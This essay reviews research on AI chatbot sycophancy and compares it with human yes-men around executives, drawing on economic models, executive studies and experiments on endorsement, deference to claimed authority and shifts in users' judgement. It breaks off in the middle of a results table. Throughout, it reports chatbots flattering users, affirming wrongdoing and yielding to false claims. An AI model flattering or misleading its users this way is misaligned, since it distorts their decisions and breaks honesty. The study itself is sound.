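The analyst has also heard the manager talk about the product and guesses that the manager expects about 100,000. Such guesses are typically off by 20,000. The research is also a clue to the manager's opinion, because both estimate the same number. It typically misses the manager's estimate by √(12² + 16²) = 20 thousand. The two clues are equally good, so the analyst's best chance of a bonus is to report the midpoint, 80,000.

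The manager may well suspect that the analyst shaded the report but can't reliably undo it. An analyst would report 80,000 after finding 60,000 and guessing that the manager expected 100,000, after finding 40,000 and guessing 120,000, or after finding 80,000 and guessing 80,000. If the manager's own estimate is 100,000, they can double the report and subtract that estimate to get 60,000, but this matches the analyst's finding only if the analyst guessed the estimate correctly. The recovered figure is typically off by √(12² + 20²), or about 23, compared with 12 for the original research.

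If two independent estimates have typical errors *a* and *b*, combining them and giving more weight to the more accurate one can produce an estimate with a typical error of *ab*/√(*a*² + *b*²). The table applies this formula to the manager's forecast.

| What the manager has to go on | Typical error (thousand units) |
|---|---|
| Own estimate only | 16.0 |
| Own estimate and an honest report | 9.6 |
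| Own estimate and a report shaded towards a rough guess of it | 13.2 |
| Own estimate and a report from an analyst who knows it exactly | 16.0 |

The honest report would have led the manager to forecast about 74,000 sales. With the shaded report, the manager's best forecast is about 87,000. An analyst who knew the manager's opinion exactly would repeat it, so the manager would learn nothing from the research they paid for.

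A manager who mistook the shaded report for an honest one would also forecast 87,000 units, but would expect a typical error of 9,600 units when it is actually 13,200. In this example, agreement makes the manager overconfident about the forecast even without praise.

The firm could stop paying for agreement. With a fixed salary, the analyst has no reason to slant the report, but also less reason to do the research properly. Prendergast shows that firms may still be better off without the incentive pay. The model also predicts that firms with this problem will centralize more decisions.

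Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that the trade-off between effort and honesty can be avoided, because a better-designed contract can get the worker both to make an effort and to tell the truth. If so, yes-men are a result of crude incentives. But managers often judge subordinates informally, by whether their work seems sensible, and a report that contradicts the manager may seem less sensible.

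The economist Robin Hanson makes a different objection in his blog post *Why Yes Men*. In the model, a manager should hide their opinion until the report is in, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. Hanson suggests that they may be showing dominance, or that they may have bosses of their own who would think less of a manager whose staff disagreed. A manager in that position would want agreement even if it made the forecast worse.

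Hiding an opinion also has drawbacks. In *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, de Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013) model a worker who gains from an accurate final estimate, not from matching the manager's. This worker has no reason to shade the report, and telling the worker what the manager already knows can prevent duplicated effort. But the worker may also rely on that information and do less research. A manager with more precise information has more reason to withhold it, because the worker would rely on it more.

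Competition for promotion can have much the same effect as the bonus. Nyman and Cummins, in *Information Management in Rank-Order Tournaments*, find that employees competing for promotion become yes-men when their supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little further information arrives. Much of corporate strategy meets these conditions, since a new plan can take years to show results. Overconfidence can therefore keep bad news from reaching an executive, because being very sure of a strategy gives subordinates more reason to agree with it. Their agreement then looks like evidence that the executive was right.

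### Lacking facts and overrating one's judgement

In the sales example, overconfidence can distort the forecast even when the bad news gets through. Suppose the analyst honestly reports 60,000, but the manager believes their own estimates are typically off by only 8,000 units, half their true typical error. The manager will then give their own estimate of 100,000 a weight of about 69% and forecast sales of about 88,000. The manager with the yes-man arrived at 87,000, so someone who saw only the two forecasts couldn't tell which manager had heard the bad news.

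When nobody changes a failing strategy, it is hard to tell whether the executives are overconfident or missing bad news, and they can easily have both problems. The flattered executives in the 2011 study seem closer to overconfident, since flattery was unrelated to how much negative information they received. McDonald and Westphal's executives, who turned to friends when results were poor, may have been missing facts or arguments that an acquaintance would have supplied.

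An honest report would lead the first manager to lower their forecast from 87,000 to 74,000. The overconfident manager has already read an honest report, so sending it again would change nothing. It would be more useful to show that manager their past forecasts next to the actual sales.

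## Four views of what this predicts for AI advice

Several writers have compared chatbots to the yes-men around a powerful boss, but they disagree about who should worry. Some think chatbots give everyone the problems powerful people have. Others think leaders are still the people most at risk. A third view is that leaders gain from an adviser with no career to protect. Two economists argue that the information in AI advice outweighs the flattery. Most of these writers argue from experience or their own evidence rather than from the studies of executives, so we have to infer which findings support them.

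### Yes-men for everyone

Mark Lewis ran several technology companies before he retired. In *Your own personal yes-man*, he recalls that other engineers were brutal about his work early in his career. As he rose, people objected less and laughed more at his jokes, though he says the jokes had not improved. He thinks chatbots now flatter everybody in the same way.

Lewis worries about the objections people stop hearing as well as the praise they receive. In one example, someone wonders aloud about a three-month road trip. The chatbot offers a route map and a playlist, but doesn't warn that the user lacks the savings or might lose their job. In the past, a spouse or coworker might have questioned the plan.

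The social psychologist Alexander Danvers makes a similar argument. The Star's *Research confirms AI is a ‘yes-man in your pocket’* (2025) quotes his warning that people who spend enough time with yes-men lose the ability to make good decisions, because nobody points out flaws or counterarguments. He fears a "collapse of humility" as more people use chatbots. He also expects more political polarisation, because a chatbot will almost never challenge someone's opinions as a neighbour might. Bright Shiny Objects' *When Everyone Has a Yes-Man in Their Pocket* (2025) summarises an article of the same name, which Danvers appears to have written for Psychology Today.

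Yes-men may also accumulate through selection. According to *Before LLM psychosis there was yes-man psychosis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, chief executives and presidents tend to keep advisers who agree with them and let the others go. Chatbot users do something similar when they choose the more flattering models. The post's main example is Vladimir Putin, whose advisers apparently led him to expect the invasion of Ukraine to be over in a few days.

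Some readers of the post objected to the word "psychosis" because it means a break from reality, not just being misinformed. One also argued that profit and market share figures keep a chief executive in touch with the facts. Ordinary users may then be at greater risk than executives, because someone who develops a private theory with a chatbot's encouragement has no quarterly results to check it against.

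The executive research supports part of this view. If ordinary people respond to praise as the executives studied by Park and colleagues did, they should also become overconfident and slow to change a failing plan. But applying the result to everyone means setting aside that the flatterers were mostly senior people and flattered high-status executives more.

We also have to set aside the finding that flattered executives heard bad news roughly as often as other executives. Lewis's worry about missing objections fits the research on employee silence better than it fits the main study of flattery.

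Lewis himself points to a difference between chatbots and human yes-men. He suggests asking the chatbot for five reasons why an idea could go terribly wrong, and says it then becomes a sobering critic. A subordinate who fears for their job may not criticize the idea so readily. But the user has to think to ask, and people who are already sure of a plan are probably the least likely to.

### Advice that outweighs its flattery

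Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, accept that chatbots favour the user's side but argue that this needn't distort what the user decides. A chatbot can flatter someone and still mention a fact or an objection they had missed. Users who expect the slant can also allow for it and "simply decode the informative content" of the chatbot's messages.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $10,000 to invest and are in similar circumstances. Ana leans towards putting $8,000 into shares and Ben towards $2,000, while an impartial adviser would suggest $5,000 to both. A chatbot that shades its advice by $1,000 towards the user's preference will suggest $6,000 to Ana and $4,000 to Ben. If they know about the shading, both can work out that the impartial figure is $5,000. If each then settles halfway between that figure and their original preference, Ana puts $6,500 into shares and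 Ben $3,500, so the gap between them shrinks from $6,000 to $3,000.

| Shading by the chatbot | Shading users allow for | Ana invests | Ben invests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | $8,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $6,500 | $3,500 | $3,000 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $6,500 | $3,500 | $3,000 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| $1,000 | None | $7,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
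| $4,000 | None | $8,500 | $1,500 | $7,000 |

The gap after advice is always $3,000 plus any shading the users fail to allow for, so doubling the flattery makes no difference if they expect it. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly argue that sycophancy matters only when it is stronger than users are accustomed to, or when users are naive about it.

They call a narrowing gap convergence and a widening one divergence. Although most of the researchers they surveyed expected divergence, an ordinary chatbot produced convergence in their experiment even though it was sycophantic. But convergence doesn't prove that people discount flattery. In the table, Ana and Ben also end up closer together when they take the $1,000 of shading at face value, because the advice is still more moderate than their first ideas.

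This view also depends on chatbots not becoming much more flattering than people expect. Conlon and Schwardmann think market forces aren't pushing in that direction, partly because users may already get about as much validation as they want.

Some of the executive research fits Conlon and Schwardmann's case, though they don't base their case on it. For instance, praise from financial analysts carried information about a company's results. And a chatbot user knows what they typed, unlike the manager in Prendergast's model of yes-men, who can't be sure what the subordinate guessed.

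Discounting works only if the chatbot shades its answer toward the user's opinion. If it only repeats that opinion, as Prendergast's best-informed yes-man would, the answer contains no other information to recover.

The flattered executives are harder to fit into this account. They stuck with failing strategies even after receiving bad news, and Park and colleagues think the executives weren't suspicious enough of the flattery. Perhaps people discount flattery better when they are making a fresh decision, whereas these executives were defending strategies they already felt they owned.

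### Leaders at greatest risk

Gautam Mukunda, who writes a column for Bloomberg and teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, thinks leaders have particular reason to be careful. Mukunda's *Leaders, beware* (2025) appeared in the Indian newspaper Mint, and a version titled *The Most Dangerous Lie AI Tells Leaders* appeared in Mukunda's own newsletter. Both begin with Mukunda asking ChatGPT why today's tennis stars don't serve as hard as earlier players did. ChatGPT replied that the game had come to value precision over power, when in fact today's players serve harder.

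Mukunda argues that a chief executive who asks AI to validate a strategy will get the same flattery, "faster, smoother, and more convincingly than any human advisor ever could". Good leaders look for people who will disagree with them, as Mukunda says Abraham Lincoln and General Stanley McChrystal did. An agreeable chatbot makes it harder for a leader to stay humble.

In *Artificial confidence* (2025), an interview for the magazine of the Swiss business school IMD, Amar Bhidé of Columbia University says that language models "play courtier, not devil's advocate". He thinks they sound completely confident while affirming what the user already believes.

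Bhidé also distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where no past case is similar enough to give reliable odds. An executive deciding how to respond to a new regulation faces uncertainty. This could make flattery more dangerous for executives, since they have few quick ways to find out that a confident answer is wrong.

Bhidé doubts that many chief executives make serious use of these tools, and says they "fib" about it to seem forward-thinking. If he is right, AI flattery can't be doing them much harm. But according to TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, 60% of executives in a 2026 Deloitte survey regularly used AI to support their decisions.

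Neither Mukunda nor Bhidé shows that leaders are harmed more than other people. Mukunda's tennis question could have misled anyone. In the TechTarget article, industry analyst Kashyap Kompella comes closer to making the comparison, arguing that executives are "particularly at risk" because employees don't always voice their concerns. The article also cites research by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which models agreed more with users who sounded certain. If flattery from colleagues makes executives surer of themselves, chatbots may therefore agree with them more too.

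Kompella also describes how a chatbot could help an executive get rid of a critic. Suppose an executive tells the chatbot that a colleague is obstructive and asks how to handle them. The chatbot hasn't seen the meetings or heard the colleague's side, so it may accept the description and recommend escalating the matter. The company might then discipline somebody who was right to object. Ordinary users can also fall out with a critical friend on a chatbot's advice, but they usually don't have the power to get the friend disciplined.

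The claim that leaders' mistakes do more damage because they affect more people is an inference from research on executives, such as Malmendier and Tate's estimate of how much a small fraction of chief executives cost their shareholders in takeovers.

This view relies on evidence that subordinates keep quiet and that executives turn to friends for advice when results are poor. It requires giving less weight to evidence that bad news still reached flattered executives, and that closer board monitoring is associated with executives consulting a wider range of people. It also assumes that a chatbot's agreement adds something to the agreement executives already get. It might add very little for an executive who hears praise every day, compared with what it adds for a clerk who rarely does.

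Executives may also misjudge things without being flattered. Angelo (2026), in *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from ‘AI psychosis’*, reports a complaint by Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box. Levie says technology executives see only AI's "happy path", meaning the cases where everything works. An executive could get this impression from a few impressive demonstrations, and a less flattering chatbot wouldn't correct it.

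### Leaders better protected

A chatbot might mention problems that employees keep from their boss, because it isn't risking a promotion. In *AI for CEOs*, Barton, Bedard and colleagues (2026) report that many chief executives already use AI to test assumptions and to identify risks their senior team "may be reluctant to raise". They work for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on AI and so has an interest in encouraging its use.

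A chatbot might also help when nobody is afraid to speak but everyone has come to think alike. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI large language models can change the way we strategise* argues that language models can act as a check on this kind of groupthink. Its example is Nokia, which kept treating mobile phones as products when the market was moving towards platforms.

Kompella thinks executives are particularly at risk, but agrees that they need somewhere private to test an argument before sharing it with colleagues. A chief executive who wonders aloud about selling a division may start a rumour or lead staff to begin preparing the sale within days.

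Training on people's preferences gives a chatbot something like a motive to agree, much as the bonus does in Prendergast's model. In that model, the manager's problem would be solved by hiding their opinion. This is much easier with a chatbot than with a subordinate of ten years, because the executive can open a new conversation and ask a neutral question. Kompella recommends asking whether to "retain, restructure, partner or divest" rather than asking the chatbot to explain why divestment is correct. Anyone can do this, but it may be more useful to a boss whose staff already know which answer is welcome.

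A chatbot that can search the company's complaints database may well disclose more than a nervous subordinate would, but it can't report a problem that nobody has written down.

Leaders may also be better protected from bad AI advice than ordinary users, because they have boards and lawyers to check it, while ordinary users may have nobody else to ask. No one clearly holds this part of the view. It is inferred from research findings that closely monitored chief executives consult people with more varied perspectives, and that poor results eventually make dismissal more likely.

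The same research gives reasons to doubt this protection. Outside directors were among the flatterers in the study by Park and colleagues, and some directors seem to have won their seats by being agreeable. Ithai Stern told Henretty that he became interested in the subject during the Enron scandal, when people were asking where the boards had been. Dismissal also comes only after the firm has done badly.

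Advisers can't protect a leader who stops consulting them. Smith School of Business' *Do Chatbots Expand or Narrow Leaders’ Perspectives?* describes some executives who use chatbots alongside advice from trusted associates, and others who use them instead of it. Thomson Reuters reports that the chief executive of the games company Krafton bypassed his legal team to ask ChatGPT for advice. Ordinary users don't have legal teams, but their friends and relatives usually don't depend on them for a job and may find it easier to disagree.

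### Where the views conflict

Some of these views are compatible. For example, chatbots could isolate many ordinary users and still do more damage when advising a chief executive. The disagreements are mostly about four factual questions.

| View | Does AI flatter as people do? | Does it mislead users? | Do users lose other sources of correction? | Does power make the effect worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
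| Yes-men for everyone | Closely enough to have similar effects | Often | Yes, as chatbots replace critical friends and colleagues | Not necessarily |
| Advice outweighs flattery | It slants advice, but users can allow for this | Not usually | Not part of the argument | Not part of the argument |
| Leaders at greatest risk | Yes, and it adds to flattery from staff | Often, especially when they are already sure | Leaders already hear too little dissent | Yes |
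| Leaders better protected | No, because it has no career to protect | Less often when other people check the advice | Leaders keep their advisers | No, and leaders may gain |

To find out whether chatbots mislead users, researchers need to compare the decisions of people who consulted a chatbot with those of similar people who didn't. Comparing a chatbot's answers with people's answers to the same questions won't settle this.

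Users could lose their other sources of correction slowly, over months. A chatbot's advice might help a user make a better decision today, but the user might gradually stop asking the friend who would have caught a worse mistake next year. An experiment that ends after one conversation would measure only the improvement.

The effect of power is harder to study, because leaders differ from other people in their confidence, their advisers and the decisions they face. If chief executives followed bad AI advice more often than clerks did, the cause might be overconfidence that came with power, or it might be that the answers they needed were harder to check. Even if both groups were equally easy to mislead, the chief executives' mistakes could do more harm to other people.

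## Whether an AI flatters as a subordinate does

Chatbots can be everyone's yes-man only if they flatter in roughly the way employees do. They endorse what people do far more often than human advisers do, at least when the advisers are strangers. But there is little evidence on whether chatbots flatter important people more.

### What each gains from flattering

An employee has less reason to flatter a boss who can no longer grant promotions. A language model's tendency to agree comes mostly from its training, so it can flatter even an intern who has no power to reward it.

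The company that built the model does gain if users come back. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, attributed sycophantic behaviour to deliberate training after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. But a company wants customers to return for years, while an employee may need only one recommendation. The company's incentive to flatter therefore depends on how much flattery users want, and it has a reason to reduce the flattery if users find a fawning chatbot useless and leave.

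### How much agreement users want

Two sets of experiments seem to disagree about this. Cheng and colleagues had participants either read replies to someone else's dilemma or discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. People who got sycophantic replies rated them 9–15% higher in quality than other participants rated critical ones. They also trusted the model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

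Conlon and Schwardmann had each participant discuss some decisions with an ordinary chatbot and others with a more sycophantic one, which was instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. On a five-point scale, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, which they did about 65% of the time across both chatbots. These differences are tiny. Switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 raised rated usefulness by 0.18 points, nearly three times as much as the extra sycophancy lowered it.

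The results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compared sycophantic chatbots with different alternatives. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the alternative criticized what the user had done. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, the alternative already mostly agreed with the user, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. People could easily prefer mild agreement to both criticism and gushing.

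Neither team compared an ordinary chatbot with an even-handed one, a comparison that would show whether users would accept less flattery than they get now. This may be hard to test, because people in Cheng and colleagues' study often took "neutral" replies as approval.

The subjects of the conversations also differed. Hearing that you treated your sister badly is much more unpleasant than hearing that your forecast of a company's earnings is too high. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks also paid a bonus for a good decision, which gave participants a reason to value accurate advice. An executive might therefore want candour about a sales forecast but reassurance about how they handled a round of layoffs.

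Opinion outside the laboratory is also divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed online discussions about ChatGPT and found serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9% of them. Other users defended the chatbot's validation as a legitimate therapeutic technique.

Human flatterers may still have an advantage. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed a person had written them. Those participants rated the replies 0.64 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale, and trusted the adviser's integrity about a point more.

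### How much chatbots flatter

Cheng and colleagues also compared 11 models with human advisers. They measured the share of replies that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that explicitly took a side.

| Material | Human endorsement | Average model endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors had been in the wrong, according to other users | 0% | 51% |
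| 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful actions | Not given | 47% |

The paper's summary says models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats this as "49 percent more likely". The figure is almost certainly in percentage points. For requests for advice, the paper reports that humans endorsed 39% of users' actions and that the average gap between models and humans was 48. If 48 were a relative increase, the average model would have endorsed only about 58% of these actions. But according to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic model was 38 points above the human rate, at 77%. For the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero, so a percentage increase would be meaningless. The paper doesn't explain how the 49 was calculated, but the average of the gaps of 48, 51 and 47 is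 48.7.

On requests for advice, models endorsed users' actions about 2.2 times as often as people did, a relative gap much bigger than 49%. The overall average is harder to interpret because it appears to count human endorsement of the harmful actions as zero, and the zero for the Reddit posts follows from how the researchers chose them.

One of these posts came from someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

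Models differed widely on the Reddit posts. Gemini endorsed the author in 18% of cases and Qwen in 79%, so how much flattery a user gets may depend heavily on the chatbot. The rates also leave out many replies that didn't take a clear side. On the requests for advice, the median model's rate is based on only 885 of the 3,027 questions.

According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, the human answers came from professional advice columnists and the most popular replies on Reddit, not from subordinates. These advisers had nothing to gain from the person asking and would probably never meet them. Employees would presumably endorse their boss's actions more than 39% of the time, but the researchers didn't put the questions to employees. The comparison is therefore more relevant to ordinary users, who might otherwise have asked a stranger, than to executives surrounded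 by staff.

The comparison is rougher for the frequency of praise. Colleagues' reports in the 2011 study of chief executives suggest that a typical executive heard about one exaggerated compliment on their strategic insight each week. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent their ordinary chatbot a standard opening message about each of 30 decisions, its first reply leaned towards flattery on 29 of them. Someone who consults a chatbot several times a day could therefore get more praise in a day than such an executive got from colleagues in a month, though much of the chatbot's praise would be milder.

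To find out whether chatbots are becoming more sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, with two messages for each decision, one leaning each way. An AI judge counted the considerations in each reply that supported or opposed the user's leaning. All 102 models gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones, but none was as slanted as the deliberately sycophantic chatbot. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024 (an estimated change of −0.24 percentage points a year).

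The comparison includes the models behind the leading chat products as of September 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It is good evidence against a steep rise, but it could miss a small one. Conlon and Schwardmann switched to a different AI judge for models added after April 2026 because the first judge's developer had retired it. If the new judge counted fewer supporting considerations, the switch could hide an increase. They also scored a reply as evenly balanced if the judge found no considerations on either side, which happened about 27% of the time.

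Counting arguments can also miss flattery in the rest of the reply. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, found that about 19% of responses passed the audit's basic check but scored 3 or more for sycophancy. In the third generation, the more sycophantic responses tended to be less truthful.

Judging a model by its first replies may also understate the sycophancy users get over a long conversation. Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model.

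### Whether chatbots defer to status

Chief executives with high standing received more flattery than those with less. A chatbot can flatter high-status users more only if it has some sign of their status, such as a mention of their job. Several teams have tested whether models agree more with people who claim expertise or authority, with mixed results.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, together with a user's wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average. Each model agreed about as often with users who described themselves as beginners as with those who claimed to be experts, such as a professor of computer science, and its agreement varied by no more than 4.4%. The models' internal activity was also similar for beginners and experts, which suggests that the models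 hardly distinguished between them.

A larger and more recent test had a similar result. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models, adding a right or wrong suggestion in 21 wordings. The study compared users who claimed to be experts with users who said they weren't, and users who said they would be evaluating the answer with users who said they always trusted AI. Within each comparison, the wording changed accuracy by at most two percentage points.

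Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found a different result for medical questions, where models gave in more often to self-described physicians than to laypeople. They tested five models on 500 questions, each paired with a false claim, across 1.2 million trials. The user either made the claim in the first message or challenged the model after it had answered correctly.

| User's stated role | Gave in when the claim came first | Gave in when challenged after a correct answer |
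|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Nurse | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Medical student | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| Physician | 2.9% | 9.0% |

Individual models differed widely from the averages. When challenged, one version of DeepSeek gave in to 20.8% of physicians and 9.8% of laypeople, while GPT-OSS-120B gave in to fewer than 1% of users in any role. The models also deferred to medical students more than to nurses, which is hard to explain as respect for seniority. They may have been responding to the students' training as doctors.

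The effects can be much larger when the authority is someone other than the user. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models medical exam questions with a hint that a particular person favoured a wrong answer. When that person was a board-certified physician, accuracy fell to between 15% and 34%. The same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question and Joswin and colleagues put it after, which might explain part of the difference between their results.

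Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared the effect of outside authority with that of the user's own. They gave eight models a wrong answer and attributed it either to a "verified source" or to the user, described as an expert who was pretty sure of it. Citing the source reversed 45–88% of correct answers in seven of the models, and in most of those it had a larger effect than citing the user. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resisted both. An executive who pastes in a consultant's report may therefore get more agreement than one who mentions their job title.

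These experiments mostly used questions with known answers, but executives often ask questions whose answers nobody can look up. Models are easier to sway when they are uncertain. In tests described in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), researchers asked models the same question repeatedly to see whether their answers varied, then suggested an alternative. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched to the alternative 14% of the time if its answers had been consistent and 30% if they had varied. Models were also generally more likely to switch if the suggestion came from an authority, such as a panel of senior economists. For GPT-5.4, authority seemed to matter only when the model was uncertain. Status might therefore matter more for questions of strategy than for questions with known answers.

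The behavior in these experiments still differs from flattering a boss. A physician is more likely than a layperson to be right about medicine, so deferring to one is often sensible, even though the claims in these tests were false. Board seats and club memberships, which Park and colleagues used to measure executives' standing, are much weaker evidence that someone is right. A closer test would give a model the same doubtful plan from a chief executive and from a trainee, neither of whom claimed any special knowledge. None of these experiments did that, so there is little evidence that chatbots flatter powerful users more.

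Powerful users might still get more agreement because of how they write. Like the AI Security Institute, Seo and colleagues found that models agreed more with users who sounded certain. The most misleading wording in their tests was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points when X was wrong. Some models may have treated this as a request to repeat the group's opinion, but people who speak for a company often write "we".

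Models can also respond to status among themselves, though not quite as employees do. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which two models could defer to each other's answers. When the more capable model also had the higher-status label, it deferred 37% of the time, down from about 76%. The weaker model deferred about as often as before.

### Who sees the flattery

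When a leader rewards a flatterer, other people often notice. Rogers and colleagues argue that observers can see the flatterer's motive and expect a shrewd leader to see it too, so they judge the leader naive and less competent. These judgements also affected how committed observers felt to the leader and how fair they thought the organization was. Leaders whom the observers didn't know well could benefit, because granting a favour made them seem warmer.

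This gives leaders a reason to be careful even if they enjoy the praise. A manager who promotes a flatterer can expect the rest of the office to talk about it. Someone who follows a flattering chatbot's advice doesn't take that risk, because colleagues see the decision but not the conversation behind it. They may think the decision is poor without suspecting flattery. A chatbot also never asks for a promotion, the kind of request that often reveals a human flatterer's motive.

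People can recognise a flattering chatbot when asked to look for it. In tests of *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy, raters scored highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher than less sycophantic ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score for a highly sycophantic chatbot was higher than about 99% of the scores for the others. People seeking advice may be less alert. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues frequently described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

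A human flatterer also risks being caught in a contradiction. A subordinate who tells the head of sales that the price is too high and the head of production that it is too low will be in trouble if the two talk. Conlon and Schwardmann did the equivalent with chatbots by sending each question twice with opposite leanings. Any user could do the same in a couple of minutes, but a user pleased with the first answer has little reason to.

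Conversations with a chatbot usually leave a written record, unlike compliments over lunch. A board that wanted to know how a chief executive had reached a decision could read the whole exchange and see where the chatbot dropped an objection. But the board would first have to know about the conversation, and the chief executive may be the only person who does.

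## Whether AI flattery distorts judgement

A chatbot could endorse nearly everything its users do without changing what they think or decide. Park and colleagues argue that flattery first raises chief executives' opinion of their own judgement, which then affects their choices. Psychologists and economists have tested versions of both steps on several thousand chatbot users. They assigned the flattery at random, which Park and colleagues couldn't do.

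The results look contradictory. People who discussed a quarrel with an agreeable chatbot were more certain that they were right than people who talked to a critical one. But people who discussed an economic decision with an agreeable chatbot moved, on average, away from their first idea.

### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being one of the people in a quarrel. Reddit users had judged that person to be at fault, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the person had done. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they would be to apologise or otherwise put things right.

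In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do. Cheng and colleagues asked for fairly minor and ambiguous conflicts, partly to avoid distressing participants and partly to leave them room to change their minds.

The table compares people who received approval with people who received disapproval.

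| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or as AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People who had received approval were also less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person. Half did so, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

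A warm tone made no difference to these effects, and neither did whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply, although they trusted the supposed person more. The effects were stronger among participants who thought the adviser was objective. One likely cause is that the approving replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often.

The weakness of these experiments is that every participant received advice. In the live chats, the reported figures imply that people rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 after approval and 4.2 after criticism. Without a group that had no conversation, we can't tell whether flattery raised the ratings, criticism lowered them, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison.

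### Political opinions and self-ratings

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants in total, including some who received no relevant advice. In the first, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, some with a version instructed to validate their views, and some with a version instructed to question them. The rest talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were about it, before and after the conversation.

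Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than those of the group that talked about pets. The ordinary chatbot didn't significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers.

Flattery can therefore push people further in the direction they already lean, even compared with no advice. But the effect was small, and the study used a chatbot that the researchers had told to flatter.

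The second experiment extended the method to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with GPT-5 as the chatbot. The third, with 1,183 participants and models from three companies, separated agreement backed by facts from agreement without them. Agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeable ones when the chatbots supplied facts, but not when they only validated or disagreed. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

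The executive research couldn't separate the effects of praise and agreement. One-sided facts seem to change chatbot users' opinions more than compliments do. A manager may enjoy being told that a planned price cut is shrewd, but three true facts in its favour are more likely to affect how strongly they believe in it.

Just a few minutes of agreement about politics from the sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Of the experiments' results, this is the closest to the self-enhancement that Park and colleagues found among flattered executives. However, nobody else rated these participants, and the experiments didn't link higher self-ratings to worse decisions.

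### Finding a hidden rule

A chatbot can also mislead people by choosing which true things to show them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule that produced them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even.

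In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. After the first round, the sequences came from GPT-5.1. If a player guesses that the numbers must go up by two, the sequence 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the true rule, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. The sequence 2-8-14 fits only the true rule, which shows the player that the guess is wrong.

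The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups of players.

| Chatbot's instructions | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
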